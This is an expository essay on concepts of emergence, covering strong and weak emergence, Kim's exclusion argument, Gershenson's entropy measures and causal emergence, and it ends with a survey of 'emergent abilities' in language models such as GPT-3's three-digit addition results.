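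Chalmers is more cautious about downward causation. It would require laws under which certain high-level configurations always have certain consequences. He sees nothing incoherent in this but knows of no compelling example. He thinks the most interesting candidate comes from interpretations of quantum mechanics in which a system evolves smoothly until a measurement makes its state jump. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If the criterion is high-level, a fact about the whole arrangement changes what the particles do. But not every interpretation includes such jumps, and Chalmers regards the question as wide open.

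### Kim's exclusion argument

From 1989 onwards, Kim developed the best-known argument against downward causation. Suppose a woman's thirst makes her reach for a glass of water. Her thirst depends on a brain state and occurs whenever that state does. Her reaching is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the same brain state. If her thirst differs from the brain state and also causes the reaching, then the reaching has two sufficient causes. Two stones can hit a window at the same moment, but it is hard to believe that such a coincidence happens every time somebody acts on a mental state.

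The same problem arises if thirst causes only other mental states, such as a desire to drink. That desire depends on a later brain state, which the earlier brain state causes. The desire therefore has two causes, the thirst and the earlier brain state.

Wilson divides the argument into six premises and connects the rejection of each with a familiar position:

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
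| Dependence: thirst depends on a physical state at the same time | Substance dualists, who regard the mind as a separate substance |
| Reality: thirst exists | Eliminativists |
| Efficacy: thirst has effects | Epiphenomenalists |
| Distinctness: thirst is not identical with the physical state | Reductive physicalists, including Kim |
| Causal closure: every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Strong emergentists |
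| No systematic double causation: effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes | Non-reductive physicalists, who consider this kind of double causation harmless |

O'Connor's 1994 definition includes dependence, in the form of supervenience, so he has to reject causal closure. In 2005 he and Hong Yu Wong weakened dependence as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proposed that the parts cause an emergent property over time. If this causation involves chance, the same arrangement of parts could occur without the property.

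Someone who accepts Chalmers's arguments about consciousness can keep causal closure by denying that experiences have effects. This view has a serious drawback, because a person's pain would then play no part in explaining why she believes she is in pain.

The exclusion argument does not refute strong emergence in O'Connor's sense, because defenders of that view deny causal closure. But it does show they are committed to saying that if thirst has an irreducible influence on the body, a complete physical account of the woman's brain and muscles would fail to explain why her arm moves.

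### Wilson's two forms of emergence

Wilson uses the last two rows of the table to define two forms of emergence. Her definitions refer to a feature's powers, which are what it contributes to the effects its owner can bring about. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, but falls when dropped because it has mass. In both forms of emergence, a feature S depends on a feature P that the underlying arrangement of parts has at the same time.

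- S is **strongly** emergent if it has at least one power that P does not have.
- S is **weakly** emergent if it has some of P's powers but not all of them.

Strong emergence avoids double causation because S does something that P cannot do, at least not on its own. In weak emergence, the thirst and the brain state share a single power to make the woman reach for the glass, so there is no coincidence to explain. The thirst is distinct from the brain state because it has fewer powers. It also matches the effect better, since she would have reached for the glass even if a slightly different brain state had made her thirsty.

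Wilson's definition of weak emergence differs from both Bedau's and Chalmers's because it involves neither simulation nor surprise. For example, she thinks gliders may well qualify as weakly emergent, although the path of a lone glider does not meet Bedau's definition.

Critics ask why anyone should count S as an additional feature if P already has all of S's powers. Wilson answers that the special sciences give good reason to believe in such features, so those who deny them need an argument. This makes it reasonable to accept weak emergence as she defines it, but a reductionist who cares more about simplicity can still decline to. She also defends strong emergence as possible in principle and believes that free will is probably a real case. She finds little support for strong emergence in complex systems without minds.

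### Does strong emergence do any scientific work?

Bedau concedes that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". By definition, the new power cannot come from combining the powers of the parts, so he asks where it comes from. He also considers the idea scientifically irrelevant. O'Connor had cited proposals by Michael Polanyi about embryonic cells and by Roger Sperry about consciousness, but Bedau noticed that recent philosophical work on emergence kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of them about 25 years old. He took this as a sign that no active research programme existed.

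Defenders reply that physics has accepted new fundamental forces before. Physicists posited the weak nuclear interaction when the decay of atomic nuclei seemed to violate conservation laws. Since a nucleus has parts, Wilson sees this as a precedent for interactions that appear only in composite things. The equations of physics do not rule out more such interactions. Schrödinger's equation, for instance, describes how a system changes given the energies involved, but does not specify which kinds of energy exist. O'Connor and Wong add that the parts may always have had a disposition to produce the emergent property together, but that this disposition remains hidden until they form the right structure.

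These replies largely answer the charge of magic, because a new basic law would be no stranger than the existing ones, but they supply no evidence. The defenders use Brian McLaughlin's point about the equations, but he also wrote that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The weak interaction is a precedent because the known forces could not explain certain measurements, and nobody has comparable measurements of brains or cells.

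Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe what would have to be true. A brain consists of electrons, quarks and other particles, and quantum field theory makes definite predictions about how they behave. If consciousness has an irreducible influence on the brain, some of those predictions must be wrong there. Carroll and Parola show how this could happen without contradicting past experiments. In simplified notation, the next state of a particle i would be

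aᵢ(t + Δt) = F_self(aᵢ) + F_int(aᵢ, others) + σ(a) · F_new(aᵢ, others, b)

where aᵢ is the particle's current state and a is the state of all the particles. The first two terms describe how the particle behaves by itself and how it interacts with others. The third contains b, a high-level variable that the states of the particles do not determine. The factor σ is zero when only a few particles interact, as in a typical physics experiment, and differs from zero in special arrangements such as a brain. Physicists could then have a theory that passed all their usual tests but failed for brains.

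The new variable b is essential because, if the third term depended only on the particles, it would belong in a better theory of particles, and Carroll and Parola would call the apparent downward causation "counterfeit". They see no reason in current physics to believe in the third term and many reasons to doubt it. A full theory would also have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect conservation laws to within experimental limits. Their equation makes O'Connor's kind of emergence a coherent, testable hypothesis, but no known observation supports it.

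### Bar-Yam's parity example

In 2004 the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam proposed a mathematical use of "strong emergence" that requires no new physics. The term applies to a constraint on a whole system that cannot be found by examining any smaller group of its parts. His example is parity, or whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even or odd.

Suppose that a device produces strings of three bits, always with an even number of ones. There are four such strings, and the device produces them equally often:

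```
0 0 0
0 1 1
1 0 1
1 1 0
```

An observer who sees only one position finds 0 and 1 equally often, and one who sees any two positions finds 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, as with fair coin tosses. No amount of data about single bits or pairs will reveal the constraint. The observer can detect it only by looking at all three bits together, because three fair coins would produce eight different strings and the device produces four.

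The same is true for strings of any length. Half of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings have an even number of ones. Among these, every pattern appears equally often in any n − 1 positions, because the remaining bit can always make the total even. An observer who saw only 999 positions of a thousand-bit string would find nothing unusual, however long they watched.

This is a precise sense in which a whole can have a property that its parts and all smaller groups of parts lack. But it is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because his definition allows deduction from every truth about the parts, including which values occur together. Someone with that information can deduce the property by adding up the ones in each string. An observer who sees only two positions cannot deduce it because part of the low-level description is missing. The third bit in this example is the XOR of the first two,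 and Chalmers does not count XOR gates as emergent even in a weaker sense.

The constraint has no downward influence of O'Connor's kind either. If the device sets two bits at random and a circuit computes the third, the circuit is why the total is always even, and nothing else needs to act on the bits.

### Computer programs

The same reasoning applies to computer programs, including language models. A computer's next state follows from its current state and the instruction it carries out. When a language model produces text, the relevant facts are the code, the stored numbers (mainly the model's parameters), the input and the random seed, which is a number that fixes the apparently random choices among possible tokens. Anyone with these facts could, in principle, work out every token with pencil and paper. The calculation would take far longer than a lifetime, but Chalmers's definition concerns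 what is deducible in principle. The program's behaviour is therefore not strongly emergent relative to these facts.

Some computers use physical noise instead of a seed, and some carry out operations in an order that varies slightly between runs. The argument then has to include the noise and the order of operations among the inputs, just as Bedau treats chance events as external conditions. Chalmers lists connectionist networks, which are networks of simple connected units like those in language models, among the systems whose high-level behaviour can be deduced from the low level, "perhaps with great difficulty".

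O'Connor's definition gives the same result. If a program as a whole had an irreducible influence on the machine, some memory cell would hold a different value from the one the instructions and hardware produce. Engineers would treat this as a fault, and no one has found that language models depend on such faults. The output may still be weakly emergent, since there may be no shorter way to derive it than running the program.

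The argument covers only what a program does. If Chalmers is right that the physical facts about a person's brain do not imply that the person is conscious, then the code, stored numbers, inputs and seed would not imply that a program is conscious either. Someone who had all of this information could deduce every sentence in which a language model describes its experiences without knowing whether it has any experiences.

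## Gershenson's definition: information present at one scale and absent at another

In *Emergence in artificial life*, the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson (2022) defines emergence as information that a description at one scale contains and a description at another scale lacks. His definition starts from how people describe a whole and its parts, whereas strong emergence is a claim about what the whole adds to its parts. The article first appeared as a preprint in 2021 and was published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2023.

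A scale here is a level of description, such as molecule, cell or organism. Gershenson's main example is life. A description of a cell contains the information that it is alive, but a description of its individual molecules does not. Scales can also differ in time, as when slow changes result from fast ones.

Gershenson uses "information" broadly enough to describe anything people can name, including atoms, ideas and money. Unlike matter and energy, information can appear and disappear. For example, prices can change overnight while the molecules in a banknote stay the same. He suspects that some puzzles about emergence come from assuming that the new property must be conserved. This is a good answer to the worry about getting something from nothing if the "something" is a property like a price. It doesn't help someone who claims that a whole has a new power to move matter, because energy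 is conserved.

Gershenson does not count a large-scale property as emergent if it can be derived completely from the small-scale description. A "Mexican wave" in a stadium is emergent, but the flow of cars on a nearly empty road is not, because it can be fully described from the behaviour of the individual drivers. He also allows small-scale properties to emerge from the large scale. Social norms shape how individuals behave, so some properties of a person emerge from society, although a person's performance in a workout usually does not.

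Gershenson thinks that emergence, like life, comes in degrees, so researchers can compare how emergent different systems are. He expects the objection that his definition is vague. He replies that sharp definitions tend to work only in particular contexts, and that others can derive a sharper one from his when they need it. This is a fair defence of a general notion, but much then depends on the sharper versions, including his own proposed measure.

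### Artificial life as the simpler case

Gershenson admits that saying "life is emergent" does not explain much. He plans to study emergence first in artificial systems, which are simpler than organisms and can be controlled more precisely, and then apply the results to biology. He concedes that artificial life has not yet had an explicit impact on biology, although biologists now routinely use computational models.

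Gershenson finds emergence easiest to observe in soft artificial life, such as simulated flocks and the Game of Life, because simulations leave out physical and chemical detail. In hard artificial life, the components of one robot can together produce behaviour that none of them has, and a group of robots can reach goals that no single robot could. Robots have to cope with a real environment, which makes them more realistic than simulations but harder to build. Wet artificial life has produced droplets that move by themselves and take on complex shapes. It also includes "xenobots", which researchers design with artificial evolution and build from frog embryo cells. Gershenson finds it amazing that this branch has made any progress, because the space of possible chemical reactions is so large.

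Gershenson's definition covers more than Bedau's. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues showed that irreducibility is a condition for open-ended evolution, in which new forms never stop appearing. Gershenson counts open-ended evolution as an example of emergence, but he does not require irreducibility for emergence in general. A lone glider can therefore be emergent in his sense, even though its path has a short derivation and so fails Bedau's test.

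### When is it useful to call something emergent?

Gershenson replaces the question "Is it emergent?" with "When is it useful to describe it as emergent?" and leaves open whether emergence exists independently of observers. The concept is useful to someone who wants to know how events at one scale affect another, but not to someone interested in only one scale. Gershenson and colleagues had taken the same approach to self-organisation, which they considered a useful description when an observer sees a pattern at a higher scale and is also interested in the lower one.

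In *Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson (2024) borrows an example from the cybernetician Stafford Beer. Ice cream that thaws at room temperature gains entropy, so a physicist might call it self-disorganising. But it also approaches the temperature and texture at which people like to eat it, so someone who wants to eat it might call it self-organising. Whether the label is useful also depends on the question, since calling a group of people self-organising doesn't help a researcher who only wants to know their average height.

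The choice of categories can even reverse the result of a measurement, as Gershenson and Francis Heylighen pointed out in 2003. Suppose a system has four possible states: a1, a2, b1 and b2. At first it is equally likely to be in a1 or b1, and later it is equally likely to be in a1 or a2. An observer who distinguishes only the letters is unsure of the letter at first but later certain that it is a, and so correctly finds that the system has become more orderly. An observer who distinguishes only the numbers is certain at first that the number is 1 but later unsure, and so correctly finds that the system has become less orderly.

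Gershenson compares scales to frames of reference in relativity, none of which is the "real" one. He says people can still be objective about emergence if they first agree on the context. The comparison is only partly convincing, because relativity includes exact rules for converting measurements between frames and Gershenson has no such rules for contexts.

Gershenson's approach avoids the main problem with defining emergence by surprise, which is that surprise wears off as people come to understand a system. Gershenson (2024) makes this objection himself in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*. A description at two scales need not become less useful over time, since it helps as much with a familiar flock as with a new one.

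A drawback of this approach is that two researchers who disagree about whether a flock is emergent may just have different purposes, in which case no fact about the flock can settle their dispute. Gershenson also argues that life has to be emergent for anyone who wants to explain living systems from non-living components. If molecules are not alive and organisms are, this follows almost directly from his definition, but it does not explain how the molecules produce an organism.

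### Downward causation as a change of scale

Gershenson regards emergent properties as real in the sense that they influence the physical world, so he has to explain downward causation. He calls it "simply the effect of a change of scales". For example, the rule for the cells produces the glider, but an observer can equally say that the glider's movement determines which cells are alive. In biology, molecules produce a living cell, and the cell restricts what its molecules can do. Many biological molecules would break down outside an organism, and most would never have existed without one.

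Gershenson uses money as an example of something that is not physical. The value of shells, coins or bits depends on people agreeing about it, not on the objects' physical properties. People dig up a mountain to get a mineral because they value it. The digging violates no law of physics, but Gershenson argues that nobody could predict it from those laws alone. He concludes that information has a downward causal effect on matter and energy.

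This may not answer Kim's exclusion argument, according to which a complete physical cause leaves nothing for a separate higher-level cause to contribute. Suppose that a glider reaches an empty part of the grid and a dead cell there comes alive. At the scale of cells, the cause is that exactly three of its neighbours were alive. At the scale of gliders, the cause is that the glider arrived. If the glider is just those living cells under a shorter description, these are two descriptions of one cause, so the event is not caused twice. But Kim could accept this, because he denies that the higher-level cause is distinct from the physical one. The glider then has no influence beyond that of the cells.

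Gershenson largely agrees about gliders. In 2024 he wrote that they do not change the rules of the game, and that the rules are all one needs to compute what happens next. In a footnote, he cites his own 2007 book for the view that it is a conceptual mistake to speak of causation between scales, because phenomena occur at every scale and only people's descriptions are limited to one. In the same footnote, he reports a conversation with the physicist David Wolpert, who does not believe in downward causation but grants that it may sometimes be easier in practice to predict small-scale events from large-scale properties. Wolpert compares this to the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

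The argument about money is weaker. The laws of physics alone do not predict any particular event. Even to predict an eclipse, an astronomer needs to know where the sun, the earth and the moon are. If the laws and the complete physical state of the miners, their customers and the mountain together fully account for the digging, then the digging has a sufficient physical cause and the exclusion argument applies. Otherwise, Gershenson has to reject causal closure, and he would need evidence that physics gives wrong predictions for people.

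Gershenson commits himself to neither option, so his answer changes the subject from causes to descriptions. It explains well why biologists and economists talk about wholes that act on their parts, and why they would lose a lot by giving this up. But such talk could be useful even if Kim's argument is right. Gershenson could have gone further by using Wilson's idea that a higher-level feature has only some of the powers of its physical basis. A sum of money has the same value in coins as in a bank's computer, so the value plausibly has fewer powers than either. But he defines emergence in terms of information and makes no claim about powers.

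### Entropy as a measure of emergence

To measure emergence, Gershenson uses the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for telecommunications. Suppose that a source produces symbols from an alphabet of n symbols, and that pᵢ is the probability of symbol i. A symbol with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a rare symbol carries more than a common one and a certain one carries none. Entropy is the average over all the symbols:

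H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Its largest possible value is log₂ n, which it reaches when all the symbols are equally likely. Gershenson divides by this maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, and he calls the result emergence. He then defines self-organisation S and complexity C from it:

E = H / log₂ n

S = 1 − E

C = 4 · E · S

The factor 4 makes the largest possible value of C equal to 1, which occurs when E and S are both 0.5. For a string of zeros and ones, log₂ n is 1, so E is simply the entropy. If one bit in ten is a one, for example, E is −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137, or about 0.47. Other proportions give these values:

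| Share of ones | E | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Self-organisation is highest in a string that never changes, emergence is highest in one with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and complexity is highest between these two extremes.

Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, tried to justify the first of these formulas. Shannon had proved that, apart from a constant factor, his formula is the only one that meets three conditions. Small changes in the probabilities must cause only small changes in the measure. With equally likely outcomes, the measure must grow with their number. If a choice consists of two successive choices, the measure for the whole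 must be the weighted sum of the measures for each. Fernández and colleagues argue that a measure of emergence should meet the same conditions. To support the second, they imagine a process that goes from n equally likely states to n + k. An observer then needs more information to know which state the process is in, and they say that emergence has occurred. But the example shows only that the observer's uncertainty has increased, so a reader who doubts that uncertainty is emergence still has no reason to accept the condition.

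The measures work better in some experiments. In a random Boolean network, each node is on or off, and a randomly chosen table determines its next state from the states of K other nodes on average. Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, simulated 1,000 such networks of 100 nodes and varied K. When K was low, most nodes stopped changing and E was low, while at high K most nodes kept changing and E was high. C was highest for K between 2 and 3, where researchers using other methods also find the transition between order and chaos in networks of finite size. This agreement suggests that C responds to a difference that researchers had already found to be important.

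### The same string at two scales

The string 0101010101… has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so E is 1. Read in pairs, it has four possible symbols (00, 01, 10 and 11), but only 01 occurs, so E is 0. Fernández and colleagues give this kind of example and say that researchers must choose a scale and justify it.

The example also conflicts with Gershenson's interpretation of the measure. He writes that if E is 1, people cannot know the future from the past, but in the alternating string a single bit is enough to predict all the others. The formula counts how often each symbol occurs and ignores the order. Using longer groups of bits as symbols captures some of the order, because each group records which bits follow each other.

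Gershenson and Fernández therefore recommend calculating E for several group sizes and comparing the results, which they call an emergence profile. For a pseudorandom string of about a million bits, E stayed above 0.9998 whether they read the string in single bits or in groups of two, four or eight. For the alternating string, E drops to zero as soon as the bits are grouped. They suggest that a system with a high but not maximal E across scales is more emergent than one with a nearly maximal E at one scale and almost none at others.

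They also tested elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a single row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 1, most cells alternate between 0 and 1, so E is above 0.5 for single bits and zero for larger groups. Rule 30 produces a pseudorandom pattern with a high E at every scale. Rule 110, like the Game of Life, can carry out any computation, and it produces moving structures on a regular background. For single bits, it has a high E and a low C, like the chaotic rules. It differs from them only in larger groups, where E falls and C rises.

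This is good evidence that a profile is more informative than a single number. But the result also depends on the direction of measurement and the length of the data. Gershenson and Fernández followed each cell through time, which makes the regular diagonal stripes of rules 2 and 3 appear complex. The same patterns would appear perfectly ordered if one followed the diagonals. In a 32-bit example, E falls from 0.90 for single bits to 0.19 for groups of eight. But 32 bits make only four groups of eight, and four symbols can have at most two of the eight possible bits of entropy, so E could not exceed 0.25 even if the string were perfectly random.

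For data from natural systems, researchers must also choose how to divide continuous quantities into categories. Fernández and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated Arctic lake and divided each variable's range, from its lowest to its highest value, into ten equal categories. The daily mixing between zones of the lake had the highest emergence, about 0.95, although it only varied between 45% and 55%. Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the range chosen. If the data run from 4.5 to 5.5 but the variable could range from 0 to 10, dividing the data's range into ten categories may give a high E, while dividing the full range into ten would put all the data into two categories and give a low E. They recommend using the range within which the system can survive, when researchers know it.

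### Why a fair coin is maximally emergent

A fair coin has E = 1 at every scale, so nothing can be more emergent than a series of coin tosses. This is odd, because people normally illustrate emergence with flocks and living cells. Gershenson and Fernández accept the result because, they say, the most information emerges from random processes. To show how a minimal input can yield a maximal output, they use a cellular automaton that starts with a single live cell. Under rule 0 the cell disappears after one step, while under rule 30 it grows into an endless pseudorandom pattern.

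That illustration fits their original measure better than the one Gershenson now uses. They first defined emergence as a ratio,

E = I_out / I_in

where I_in is the information that enters a process and I_out is the information that leaves it. They said that emergence occurs when the process generates more information than it received, which makes the ratio greater than 1. To simplify the formula, they then assumed a random input, for which I_in is 1, so that E becomes I_out. But 1 is already the maximum for normalised information, so no process with a random input can generate more than it received. The simplification removes the very case that the ratio was meant to detect. A wire that passes on random bits unchanged has E = 1 under the simplified formula, although it adds nothing.

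Gershenson's other reply is that typical examples of emergence are not extreme. A flock with E = 1 would consist only of constant change, and one with S = 1 would be frozen. Real flocks lie between the two and therefore have a high C. On this view, the systems that researchers call emergent have high complexity by his formulas, and the quantity he names "emergence" measures variety instead.

C also does not isolate what makes a flock interesting, because it is calculated from E alone and so contains no information that E lacks. A biased coin that lands heads 11% of the time has E ≈ 0.5 and C ≈ 1, the highest possible complexity, although each toss is independent of all the others. Gershenson describes complexity as the result of interactions between components, but the coin tosses do not interact.

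### One distribution and two scales

The definition compares two scales, but the formula for E uses the probabilities at only one. Fernández and colleagues try to connect the definition to the formula. They distinguish "dynamic emergence", in which a system's behaviour changes, from "scale emergence", in which the description changes, and argue that both produce new information, which entropy measures. Gershenson adds in *Self-Organizing Systems* that readers must take the formula to measure only the information that is absent from the other scale. But the formula has no term for the other scale, so it cannot separate new information from information already present there.

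Information theory has a quantity that would make the comparison, called conditional entropy. Suppose that someone tosses two fair coins. A list of how each coin landed has 2 bits of entropy. The number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits. Anyone who knows how both coins landed also knows the number of heads. In general, if the state of the parts fixes the state of the whole, then

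H(whole | parts) = 0

The left side is the average amount of information about the whole that someone who knows the parts still lacks. Someone who knows only the number of heads lacks half a bit about the coins on average, because when only one coin landed heads, they can't tell which. So if "information" has Shannon's meaning, a large-scale description never contains information that a complete small-scale description lacks.

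Under this definition, upward emergence can therefore occur only when the small-scale description is incomplete. Gershenson says, for example, that someone who knows everything about carbon atoms except their interactions cannot tell whether they form diamond or graphite. For the same reason, an observer who sees only some of the bits cannot detect Bar-Yam's parity constraint. This makes the definition coherent but quite modest, because even the strictest reductionist accepts that people miss something when they consider the parts separately.

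### Gliders and the limits of derivability

Gershenson does not count a property as emergent if people can derive it fully from the small-scale description. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with his favourite examples. Anyone can derive a glider by hand from the rule and five living cells, so gliders should not be emergent, yet he writes in the same article that they emerge from the rule.

Gershenson gives a partial reply in his 2024 paper on complexity and artificial intelligence. He classes gliders as weakly emergent, and says weak emergence is "in the observer" because it concerns properties that an observer describes. Strong emergence, he says, "is real" and occurs when all the information at one scale is not enough to derive the information at another. This explains why someone might call a glider emergent even though the rule is enough to derive it. But an observer also describes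 the flow of cars on a nearly empty road, which Gershenson does not count as emergent. The best way to reconcile the two cases is probably to apply his question about usefulness, so that derivability no longer decides what is emergent. People who build logic gates in the Game of Life need the concept of a glider, whereas someone who studies a nearly empty road can consider individual drivers.

Gershenson also weakens the definition of strong emergence. He conjectures that strongly emergent properties are "not computable in practice", and admits that nobody can prove this of a given property, just as nobody can prove that a number is random. Chalmers requires that the property not be deducible even in principle. Under Gershenson's version, a faster computer could make a strongly emergent property computable, so that it no longer counted as strongly emergent. His version is closer to the weakest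 of Bedau's degrees of weak emergence, which covers properties that people have to simulate only because a shorter derivation is impractical.

### Two measures that compare scales

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure that compares two scales. Their theory of causal emergence uses it to find the scale at which a system's present state most strongly affects its next state. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems (2023)* gives the example of a gas, where the collisions of single molecules look random but the gas as a whole reliably follows the laws of thermodynamics.

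Hoel and his colleagues measure the strength of the effect by "effective information". One imagines setting the system to each of its n states equally often and calculates how much the chosen state tells an observer about the next one:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ log₂(Tᵢⱼ / T̄ⱼ)

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and T̄ⱼ is the average of that probability over all the starting states. Causal emergence occurs if EI is higher for a coarse-grained description than for the detailed one.

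Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D, it always returns to D. EI for these four states is 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C into one state leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises EI to 1 bit. The coarse description's predictions are certain because it leaves out the random movements within the group. The gain of 0.19 bits is the amount of causal emergence.

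The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that this gain depends on the imagined intervention. In the four-state example, suppose that the system is in each state equally often, and so in the group three quarters of the time. The present state then gives an observer the same 0.81 bits of information about the next one in both descriptions, and the gain disappears. It arose only because the intervention sets the system to D half the time in the coarse description, but only a quarter of the time in the detailed one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation (2022)* contains two replies: observed frequencies do not traditionally measure causation, and a gain still appears for individual transitions even when there is none on average. The first reply is reasonable if the question is about interventions, but it does not explain why one should set each state equally often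 at both scales.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) considers the original theory incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information, which he argues underestimates causal emergence. Other researchers worry about descriptions that leave out too much. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later versions also require the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. The grouped state in the example could fail this requirement because it does not show whether the system is in A, B or C.

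Prokopenko and colleagues use a second measure, which Cosma Shalizi had developed in 2001. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* describes this measure, the efficiency of prediction, as a ratio. The numerator is the information that a system's past contains about its future, and the denominator is the information about the past that an observer has to keep to predict as well as possible. A large-scale description is emergent if it has a higher ratio than the description from which it derives. Gershenson and Fernández cite thermodynamics as an example, since predicting a gas from its large-scale properties is more efficient than tracking every atom.

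The measures treat the two simplest strings very differently:

| | E, single bits | E, pairs | Effective information | Efficiency of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | Undefined (0/0) |
| 010101… | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |

A fair coin's past flips contain no information about its future ones, so effective information is zero and there is no predictive information to keep. In the alternating string, one bit of the past determines everything that follows. Neither string is emergent under the two rival theories, because no coarser description of it improves on the original. Both theories are closer than E to Gershenson's own definition because they compare scales. They are also harder to use, because researchers need to know how each state leads to the next and have to search through possible groupings. E requires only a list of frequencies, and Gershenson says that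 other measures can be more useful in other contexts.

### What he has written about language models

Gershenson discusses language models only briefly in his 2024 paper on complexity and artificial intelligence. He notes that researchers have described some of their unpredictable capabilities as emergent, "sparking some controversy", but does not take a side. He calls the models' performance impressive, but describes them as "'just' ad hoc statistical engines" and doubts that the same approach will lead to an understanding of meaning. He adds that this makes no difference for many practical purposes. He also considers most artificial neural networks implicitly self-organising, because training changes the connections between their units.

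Gershenson does not apply his definition to the abilities of large language models, and it would include too much if he did. No single parameter can add two numbers, but a trained network can, so addition is present at one scale of description and absent at another. The same is true of every other ability the network has, whether it appeared suddenly or improved gradually as developers built larger models.

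His measure fits even less well. Before training, a language model gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the text it generates has an E close to 1. Training makes some tokens much more likely than others, which lowers E, so by this measure the model would become less emergent as its writing improved.

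## What researchers mean by an emergent ability of a language model

Unlike Gershenson, researchers who study language models usually reserve the word "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against model scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues compare this change to a phase transition.

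They took their evidence from published results. The main part covers eight tasks and five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Five of the tasks gave these results, with sizes in parameters:

| Task | Near chance | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
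| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 from 13 billion, LaMDA from 68 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Models of about 10 billion or fewer | Models of 70 to 280 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common false answers | Every GPT-3 model, smaller Gopher models | Gopher at 280 billion |
| Applying concepts such as "north" to a grid described in text | Smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3 at 175 billion |
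| Word in Context, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Every GPT-3 and Chinchilla model | PaLM at 540 billion |

In the other three tasks, models had to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. The evidence is broad, but some of it is weaker than it looks. For example, TruthfulQA selected questions that GPT-3 tends to get wrong, so GPT-3's poor results partly reflect that selection.

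Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it helps only models above a certain size. One such technique is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. In one experiment, this worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only at 68 billion. Another is training a model to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation, which helped with eight-digit addition in models with at least 40 million parameters.

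These thresholds vary between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different design may explain this. Taken literally, their definition fails for these tasks because the smaller model has the ability and the larger ones lack it, so the definition works only for comparisons within one family.

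### Three-digit addition

The best-known example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3. They trained models of eight sizes and gave each one 2,000 problems that involved adding two whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. Each prompt contained 50 solved problems, and only exact answers counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with results for three other tasks from the paper. In the anagram task, the model had to unscramble a word in which only the first and last letters were in place. It had to answer the trivia questions from memory.

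| Parameters | Three-digit addition | Two-digit addition | Anagrams | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 6.96 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 4.1 | 1.27 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 0.30 | 3.5 | 2.13 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 8.9 | 3.81 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 11.9 | 5.49 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 55.5 | 8.38 | 57.5 |
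| 175 billion | 80.4 | 100 | 15.1 | 71.2 |

Later papers usually quote the results for three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. These figures are accurate apart from rounding, and the model listed at 6 billion has 6.7 billion parameters.

Memorisation explains very little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 problems and found only 17. The largest model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

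The ability was not completely absent from the smaller models. Someone who always answered 999, the most common sum, would be right once in a thousand problems, or about twice in this test. The model with 6.7 billion parameters was right 18 times, which is too few to be useful but more than blind guessing would achieve.

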